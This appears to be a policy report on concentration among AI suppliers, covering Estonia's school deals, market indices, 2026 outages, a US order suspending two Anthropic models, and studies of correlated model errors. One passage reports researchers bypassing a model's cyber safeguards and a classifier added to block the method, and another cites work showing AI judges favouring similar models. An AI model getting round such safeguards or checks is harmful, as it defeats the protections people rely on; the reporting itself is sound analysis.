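Estonia's AI Leap programme ties the country's secondary schools to two companies, OpenAI and Google. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that Estonia would give all secondary school students and teachers ChatGPT Edu, a version of its chatbot adapted for education, starting with the 10th and 11th grades (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also covers technical support, help with designing teaching aids, and access to OpenAI's models for building other tools, according to EWR Online's *Estonia and OpenAI to bring ChatGPT to schools nationwide (2)* (2025). The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonia made a similar deal with Google for a version of Gemini.

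Teachers got free premium accounts for both products in August 2025, before their students had access, and 71% had activated them by March 2026, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. ChatGPT Edu now reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, according to OpenAI's *The next phase of education for countries*. Although the programme has two suppliers, a spring survey of almost 800 of its teachers found that most used ChatGPT and a third used Gemini, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026).

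A lesson can go on without a chatbot, so an outage would do little harm in the short run. Dependence is more likely to build up as Estonians adapt the products. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make ChatGPT prompt students with questions instead of simply giving answers, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Estonia would have to repeat some of that work if it switched to another company's model. In November 2026 Eurydice, the EU's information network on education, reported that AI Leap was expanding across general and vocational schools.

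In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases across the US federal government, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for one dollar per agency for a year. It soon made a similar deal with Google for Gemini. Each agency decides whether to use the products, but at that price it has little reason to refuse. The real cost comes at renewal, once staff have built their work around them.

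### From chips to chatbots

A request to an AI model passes through several layers of suppliers, and the number of choices differs at each.

Chips are the most concentrated layer. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) reports that Nvidia has 86% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models. It also reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls 70% of the most advanced chipmaking and that Taiwan has 92% of the capacity. Those two figures are unlikely to describe the same market, since no other company makes the most advanced chips in Taiwan. Either way, much of the world's supply comes from one island, and a new factory costs over $20 billion and takes three to five years to build. If that supply were interrupted, existing services would not stop immediately, because chips already in data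 centres would keep working.

A few cloud companies own many of the data centres and also invest in the model companies. Pirrone and colleagues report that Microsoft has put $13.8 billion into OpenAI and that Amazon has put $8 billion into Anthropic. The cloud companies supply the model companies with computing power, own part of them and compete with them for customers. They also depend on the model companies. Much of the growth of Microsoft's cloud business, for example, came from offering OpenAI's models.

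ThinkTech's *Vendor Concentration* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together earn 90% of the revenue from API access to the strongest models. It gives no source for the estimate, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

The AI tools that governments use are less varied than they look. The OECD lists Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat as products that governments rely on, but Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so an office that switches from Copilot to ChatGPT may still depend on OpenAI. Contractors add another layer between governments and model suppliers. According to Brookings, 72% of fully deployed US federal AI systems whose developers were known involved a contractor. Its report also cites Wall Street Journal accounts that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the operation to capture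 Venezuela's president.

### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market. Squaring gives larger companies disproportionately more weight. A market with one company scores 10,000, the maximum, and a market with ten companies of equal size scores 1,000.

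Suppose four companies sell access to AI models, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Now suppose the three largest all run their models on one cloud and the smallest uses another. At the cloud layer, the shares are 90% and 10%:

90² + 10² = 8,100 + 100 = 8,200

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. That number is 3.3 for the models and 1.2 for the clouds. If a ministry bought from the two largest model companies to have a backup, a failure of the cloud they share would still disable both.

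ThinkTech puts the HHI for the strongest models at 2,900 to 3,100, close to the invented example. That is above the 2,500 threshold it uses for a "highly concentrated" market, which the US merger guidelines lowered to 1,800 in 2023. The scores in Pirrone and colleagues' paper imply an HHI of about 5,000 for advanced chipmaking and 7,500 for AI accelerators, so chips are much more concentrated than models. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, but TSMC makes those too.

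Regulators use the HHI to judge market power, but it is a cruder measure of dependence. If the three large companies in the example each split their work evenly between two clouds, the HHI at that layer would fall from 8,200 to 4,150. But their customers would be safer only if either cloud could carry the whole load when the other failed. The HHI also doesn't measure how long customers take to switch, or whether models built by different companies from similar data, which worry Hacker and colleagues, would fail together.

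### An index of the whole industry's weak points

Pirrone and colleagues tried to sum up the AI industry's vulnerability in one number between 0 and 1. They started from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory describes kinds of production in which every input is essential and plenty of one can't make up for the lack of another. They identified five such inputs for AI models: computing power, energy, capital, talent and data.

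Each of the five inputs gets a vulnerability score, *V*, and a weight, *α*, for its importance. The scores are built from 15 indicators in total. The index is one minus the product of the five terms (1 − *V*)<sup>*α*</sup>. If any input is completely vulnerable, its term is zero and the index reaches its maximum of 1, however safe the others are.

| Input | Vulnerability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.90 | 0.30 |
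| Computing power | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Talent | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Capital | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Data | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The result was 0.82, which the researchers call extreme vulnerability. It barely changed when they varied every indicator by up to 20%, but it fell to 0.55 when they gave all the indicators and inputs equal weight, so the high result depends largely on their choice of weights. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched for the data and helped set the weights. The researchers checked all its work, but its maker, Anthropic, is one of the six companies they assessed. The published scores and formula give about 0.81 and 0.59 instead of 0.82 and 0.55, so there is a small error somewhere.

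The energy score is the weakest part of the index. AI's electricity use is growing by about 15% a year and the world's energy production by 4%, and the method gives the top score to any industry whose use grows faster than supply, even one that uses almost no electricity. When the researchers left out the two indicators they trusted least, the energy score and the whole index both rose to 1. They took this as support for their findings, but under their own theory a score of 1 would mean that nobody could produce these models, and six companies had just released new ones.

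The index also covers only the making of new models. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow the next generation of models long before it interrupted an existing service such as a hospital's letters, so the score of 0.82 is weak evidence of whether today's services would keep running. The chip figures behind the score are more useful than the total.

### Competition and open weights

Other evidence suggests that no single model company has a lasting hold on the market. Pirrone and colleagues counted seven leading models from six developers, all released within three months in late 2025. Two of those developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. Model companies are also trying to reduce their dependence on single suppliers. In October 2025 Anthropic said it would use chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, including up to a million of Google's.

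By the end of 2025, some models with published weights ranked with the best closed ones, but others did not. The OECD gives Meta's Llama models as its example of what governments host themselves, yet Pirrone and colleagues left out Llama 4 because it was less reliable than the leading models. A model somewhat behind the leaders is usually good enough for drafting letters or sorting complaints, but an organisation might not be able to switch to one in an emergency.

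Competition does more to limit prices than to prevent shared failures, because rivals can run on the same cloud. A government that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't depend on the provider's servers, but it still has to decide whose model to trust. The OECD notes that some countries restrict government use of DeepSeek. Both open-weight models on Pirrone and colleagues' list were Chinese, so a government that ruled out Chinese suppliers would have had to use a weaker open-weight model.

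## What has happened when AI models became unavailable?

In 2026 people lost access to leading AI models because of technical faults, a US government order and a ban by one large customer, the Pentagon. The faults lasted hours and the order about 18 days, and the ban was still in force in mid-November. Nobody appears to have measured the harm in money or missed services. The evidence is mainly hours of downtime, complaint counts and statements by people with a stake in the matter.

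### The morning of 3 September

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had trouble in overlapping hours. Outages at one service are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*).

Anthropic's record is the most detailed. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) takes these times from Anthropic's status page. Anthropic announced at 13:26 UTC, early morning in California, that it was investigating errors, and had found the cause by 13:41. Some models were recovering by 15:25, and engineers rolled out a fix at 16:06. The errors stopped at 16:16, according to a copy of the status page entry in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and Anthropic closed the incident at 16:23.

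The fault affected Anthropic's strongest models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, as well as the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. A hospital's letter-writing software would also have had errors if it used one of those models.

The Grok times below come from a WIRED article reposted by Fast Feed, and the OpenAI times come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

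| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 14:43 | 15:17, then a further spell of errors | A routing error |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's services were only partly down. Both companies reported raised error rates, meaning that some requests failed and others got through. Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, was not on Anthropic's list of affected models, though it had its own 19 minutes of errors earlier that morning. Schoon (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* that Google, one of the three companies that sell most of the access to the strongest models, never reported an outage of Gemini.

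US user reports about ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000, according to Notebookcheck, but they don't measure what those users lost. Cornelißen, who writes for IT professionals, argues that a three-hour outage is not serious and does not justify rebuilding anything. But he adds that a team can keep working without its ticket system and fill in the records later, whereas part of the work stops when a team loses an AI service it has built its routines around. Some Codex users had to pair their phones with the tool again after the outage.

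### Did the three outages have one cause?

None of the companies has published a common cause. The simplest explanation would be a fault at a cloud or network company that all three use, and such faults have affected AI users. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives two examples from October 2025: a database failure in Amazon's AWS cloud and a failure in the part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that directs web traffic.

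On 3 September, however, AWS, Azure and the network company Cloudflare had reported no major incident, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Status pages can miss problems, but a fault big enough to disrupt three AI companies would probably have affected thousands of other customers, who would have complained.

There is better evidence of a link between Grok and Claude. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised for the Memphis outage to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. Anthropic is such a partner. According to ITPro, it agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. In SpaceX's stock market filing, which Willison quotes, the deal also covers a second site and costs $1.25 billion a month until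 May 2029. Errors at Claude and Grok also began within minutes of each other.

This evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic did not name an outside company and declined to comment to WIRED. It also uses data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok, either because the faults were separate or because Anthropic moved its work elsewhere. The earlier errors in Sonnet 5 began at 12:37, almost an hour before Grok's problems began, so something may already have been wrong at Anthropic. A shared fault in Memphis is still the most likely explanation for the problems with Claude and Grok.

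It would not explain ChatGPT's trouble. Some users on X suggested that people shut out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A surge can expose a weakness in how a service routes requests, so this fits OpenAI's account. But the rush should have started soon after 13:30, and ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later. The rush should also have affected Gemini. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, reports that outside monitoring found a short rise in failed requests to Gemini's API. That is weak support for the idea, since such a rise could have many causes.

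ChatGPT's failure could also have been a coincidence. Notebookcheck calculates that ChatGPT was down for about eight hours in 90 days and the Claude website for about 13. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for 8 × 13 / 2,160 hours, or about three minutes in 90 days. OpenAI's routing error overlapped with Claude's errors for 34 minutes, and an overlap that long would happen by chance about once in three years. Such coincidences are probably more common than that, because both services are busiest during the American working day, when engineers are also likely to be changing things.

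A set of unrelated outages two months later shows how easily people mistake coincidence for a common cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

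Chance produces clusters like this more often than most people expect. Suppose 100 organisations are large enough for an outage to make national news, and each has one a year at a random time. An average week would have about two outages, but two or three weeks a year would have five or more.

Separate outages can also result partly from the same pressure, even when the faults differ. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch software flaws that AI had found. Other organisations were also rushing to patch, and patches sometimes break things. Microsoft, however, said that AI did not cause its outage.

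A contract connects two of the three companies involved in the 3 September outages, but nothing published connects OpenAI's routing error to either of them. Whatever the cause, anyone who kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude had neither working properly for 34 minutes. Ticong (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that a growing number of businesses rely on that kind of backup.

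### Six bad days, then 51

Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector, analysed 3.72 million problem reports from US users from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, according to Advanced Television. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Ookla counted each service separately, so a date on which two services were disrupted added two days to the total.

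Claude accounts for 39 of the 51, so the sharp rise may partly reflect its growing number of users. Few people reported problems with Claude in early 2025 because few people used it, and those months lower its median for the whole period. If its reports had grown steadily, the median would equal the number on a typical day in late August 2025. By March 2026 Claude had many more users, so reports on a moderately bad day could exceed ten times the median.

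The three services other than Claude had 12 such days in early 2026, at least twice as many as a year earlier. The increase wasn't uniform. ChatGPT had only two of the 12 days, and its median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than in April 2025. But it also had four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including 2 December 2025, with about 68,000. Far more people notice when a service with so many users fails.

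NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* points out that Ookla's counts do not measure uptime. They also miss people who use a model without knowing it, such as a doctor whose letters stop arriving and who would complain to the hospital's IT desk, not to Downdetector. The downtime hours that companies record are a better measure of reliability, although the companies decide what to record. According to Notebookcheck, the Claude website was unavailable about 0.6% of the time and ChatGPT about 0.4%.

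### A rule about foreigners that shut out everyone

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The company switched both off for every customer that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models were unaffected.

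CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown. But blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied it, because US export rules also cover releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The ban even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

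Few online services could have checked their users' nationality. A payment card roughly indicates where a customer lives, but not which passport she holds. Providers know even less about the people who use a business customer's account. A hospital's software, for example, sends every request in the hospital's name, no matter who is using it. A national eID would help only if it proved citizenship, and Estonia issues its digital identity to foreigners too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls on users' nationality.

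The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was judging its own product, but outsiders have little other evidence because, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the concern.

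The government's worry had some basis, since Anthropic itself had argued that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked on X that a company that keeps advertising its product as a weapon should expect officials to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether one narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model worldwide, and the industry had no agreed severity scale to settle the question.

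Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July, though customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. DW reports that the department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them.

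When Fable 5 was restored, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the method Amazon had found. The classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and the system then sent those to an older model, Opus 4.8.

### What customers and governments did

Security companies objected most strongly. On 14 June more than a hundred technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before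 attackers had similar tools.

This complaint is compatible with Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, because that claim covered only the vulnerabilities Amazon's method had exposed, while the defenders had lost Mythos 5 entirely. Still, neither the letter nor the interviews identify an attack that succeeded because of the ban.

The harm to other users was probably small, partly because of timing. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt a service around it, and users could go back to Opus 4.8. Banning a model that thousands of organisations had used for a year would do more harm. The research company FutureSearch forecast the episode's effect on Anthropic's value, but its figures do not cover customers' losses.

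Asianet Newsable reported that the order revived calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning models a country can use without depending on a foreign supplier. It is less clear whether any government did more than call for it. The concern is reasonable, because a letter from one country's commerce department had removed a product from every other country within hours. By contrast, when Estonia suspended its ID cards in 2017, its own cabinet made the decision, gave about a day's notice and already had an update ready.

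### The Pentagon bans a supplier

Anthropic's models kept running throughout its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use them. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn reports that in February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which required the military to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in government work.

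By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. The department had an interest in making the switch look easy, and "workflow" could mean anything from a chatbot for drafting memos to a targeting system. Even if the figure is accurate, up to a third of the workflows had not moved after more than three months, despite a direct order and a very large budget. Neither side appears to have published what the move cost or whether any work suffered.

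The courts have disagreed about the ban. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). But the Pentagon had also designated the company one under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

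The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any company that runs a model for customers can change it, so the same argument could apply to OpenAI or Google. A ministry that applied this argument consistently would have to use models it runs itself.

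## Do AI models from different companies fail together?

Suppose an office runs 100,000 benefit claims a year past two AI models, and each model gets 5% of them wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 5% of 5% of the claims, or 250. If the second model errs on 60% of the claims the first gets wrong, both will be wrong on 3,000, twelve times as many. These figures are invented, but they show that a second model is much less useful if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first.

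When two AI services go down at once, as on 3 September 2026, customers notice, but shared mistakes are harder to notice because both models keep answering. Tests published since 2025 have found that models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than expected by chance, and that stronger models do so more than weaker ones. Researchers still disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models rather than from hard questions, and about how much harm it does.

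### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

A shared model can do harm without ever breaking down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters' mistakes are independent, but both users of the algorithm get an identical list. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available. The reasoning runs like this:

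1. If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice.
2. With its own recruiter, that firm would often get the recruiter's first choice instead. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second. An independent opinion is therore worth something, and a firm would give up a little accuracy to have one.
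3. As the algorithm improves, its accuracy eventually outweighs the value of independence. From then on each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does.
4. A firm that switches also hurts its rival, because a more accurate ranking takes a better candidate out of the pool. Neither firm counts this cost. If the algorithm is only just good enough to make both switch, both make worse hires on average than if they had kept their recruiters.

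In an invented example, each firm's hire is worth 100 points on average when both keep their recruiters. A firm that switches alone gets 102 and leaves its rival with 97. If both switch, each gets 98. Each firm gains a point or two by switching, whatever its rival does, yet both end up two points worse off than if neither had switched. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's journey longer.

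The theorem applies only to a limited range of accuracy. An almost perfect algorithm would be worth sharing, because the two firms would then hire the two best people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture "is not that bad". Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe a bound from related work by Kleinberg and co-authors, which guarantees that firms choosing freely between shared and independent rankings get at least half the value of the best possible outcome. Hedden and Raghavan say the loss is usually much smaller than half.

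### Refused everywhere

The theorem is about the average quality of hires, which can look fine while the same few people are rejected every time. Researchers call it outcome homogenisation when several organisations decide separately but the same person gets the same answer from all of them. Hedden and Raghavan describe Kyle Behm, an American job applicant whom one employer after another rejected. He later learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

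Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies score 60 real résumés against job descriptions. They then simulated firms that all advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each of 20 firms picked a model at random, around 20% got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random.

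The mixture of models gave most people a chance they would not have had with a single model, but it did not come close to providing 20 independent opinions. Some of the fifth who were excluded may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case agreement between the models was correct. The exclusion rate was somewhat higher when all the firms chose models from one company, or when they all used recent ones.

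### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also compared models on questions with known answers, using two leaderboards that publish each model's answers. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

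The 60% here covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it is a different quantity from the 60% in the invented example. It matters for checking because an office can notice and look into a disagreement when the models give different wrong answers, but sees no sign of a problem when they give the same one.

Buying from two companies may not solve the problem. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. If both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, the increase was about 13 points. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared basic design about 8, and high accuracy about 5. Some pairs with no known connection were also very alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions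 that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will match on 82% of questions, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The usual correction counts only agreement beyond that 82%. If the two models match on 91% of questions, they score 0.5, because 91% is 9 of the 18 percentage points between 82% and 100%. A score of 0 means the models match only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always match.

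Goel and colleagues refined this score to account for each model's confidence and to stop counting two different wrong answers as a match. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Researchers also tested how similar mistakes affect the use of one AI model to mark another's work. Nine models marked 39 others, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one example, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71% of answers from a smaller Alibaba model as correct, compared with 67% from a stronger Meta model. On the same questions in multiple-choice form, the smaller Alibaba model scored 41% and Meta's model 51%. An office that uses one model to check another may therefore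 get the most favourable results when both models make similar mistakes.

Models can also acquire each other's faults directly, because developers often train a new model on an existing model's answers. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that groups of models trained from a common model shared more weaknesses than the groups they came from. The flawed chip library of 2017 likewise reached products that buyers had no reason to think were related.

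### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Two models might fail on the same cases only because those cases are hard. Suppose neither model ever errs on the easier half of cases, and each errs on 10% of the rest, independently of the other. Each is then wrong in 5% of all cases, and both are wrong in 0.5%. That is twice the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across all cases, even though the models share nothing.

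In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the earlier study, so this was partly a revision of the researchers' own result.

Jo and colleagues' next experiment suggests that correcting for question difficulty can go too far. Their method estimates how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong. When they included only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the excess agreement among them vanished because the method attributed all their shared mistakes to hard questions. The agreement became visible again as the researchers added models from other companies. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure when it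 is most complete. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether difficulty or similarity between models explains the agreement on that leaderboard. Goel and colleagues had found models only slightly more alike on harder questions in their data, which suggests that difficulty does not fully explain the agreement.

For someone choosing a backup, the reason both models fail on a case affects what would help, though it doesn't change how often they fail together. A better model or more information might solve a case that is hard for everyone, while a clerk might quickly get right a case that is hard only for AI models.

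Better models also make fewer mistakes, so shared errors can become rarer even as the models' mistakes overlap more. If each of the two models in the first example improved until it erred in 1% of cases, and the second erred in 90% of the cases where the first did, they would be wrong together in 0.9% of cases instead of 3%. The office would be better off, but the second model would hardly be worth paying for as a check.

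### AI traders and forecasters

In a market, a mistake made by many traders at once can move the price. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and recorded how much each would buy or sell. A sensible trader buys when the price is below what the asset is worth. The researchers removed that part of each model's behaviour and compared the rest, such as reactions to recent trends.

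Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and whether both came from the same company made no significant difference. This implies that two strong models from rival companies would tend to act more alike than two weak models from one company. The evidence that sharing a company doesn't matter is thin, however. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

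Ross and colleagues also calculated how much a crowd of different models would help. If each model's leftover behaviour has variance *σ*² and the average correlation between models is *ρ*, the variance of the average of *N* models is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

The first term shrinks as the number of models, *N*, grows, but the second stays the same. In their data, a single model's variance was 0.021, of which 0.010 was fixed. Two models achieve half of the possible reduction and ten achieve nine tenths, but adding more models never brings the variance below about half that of one model.

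In a simulated market, acting alike helped when the AI traders had good information. The price followed the asset's true value more closely as AI models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same misleading commentary, saying the asset was worth 25–30% less than its displayed value. When AI models did all the trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the result reflects their following instructions as well as poor judgement. Each simulated market used models from a single family, so the experiment is stronger evidence of the danger of shared information than of similarity between different companies' models.

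Agreement among AI models doesn't always last. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports extreme consensus among the models on the first day of a simulated freight market, but whether it lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. A carrier that everyone wants fills up or raises its price. The paper also cites an experiment by Ballestero and co-authors in which people learned to choose differently from one another when that paid better, while AI models kept making similar choices.

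In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events on the prediction site Metaculus, all of them already decided. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three act almost like a single model.

That conclusion is too strong, because his measure subtracts the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors even if they worked independently. Some of the 0.77 correlation must therefore reflect events that were hard to foresee. But Metaculus users predicted the same events much better, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so the models did share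 some avoidable mistakes.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers. They had, but no more than expected from people learning more about the events. This is weak evidence that people resisted the models' influence. Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, and that it would have needed about 500 questions to detect one reliably. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and probably less likely than most people to trust a chatbot's answer.

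### Is the worry overstated?

Raghavan, who proved the 2021 theorem with Kleinberg, has since joined Hedden in arguing that monoculture is less harmful than its critics think. They mostly discuss hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm can't shut more people out if the number of jobs is fixed, contrary to the best-known objection. When 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, however many algorithms the firms use. An applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because the firms can't all hire the same favourite. Firms that use different algorithms can also all reject the same person. If each firm has one job and a different favourite, someone they all rank second gets nothing.

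In hiring, Kim and colleagues' results support this reply. They simulated 60 applicants competing for jobs at 30 firms with one opening each. The applicants who were hired were happiest with their jobs when all the firms used the same model, because the best applicants received offers from every firm and could choose among them.

The reply doesn't apply to public services that people are entitled to. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if everyone above a fixed score is accepted, a person has better odds with several algorithms than with one. Pensions and food rations are closer to this case than to a contest for 90 jobs. When a system wrongly refuses someone's pension, nobody else receives it, so a shared error adds to the number of people who go without. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice for later work because their structure is different.

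A related worry is that one biased algorithm could shut out an entire ethnic group, whereas many algorithms are unlikely to all have the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a group can also lose out under many algorithms without coming last in any of them, and that bias is easier to find and fix in one algorithm. Which arrangement is riskier depends on assumptions about the algorithms. The measurements of shared errors weaken the case for variety, because models trained on similar data may well have similar biases.

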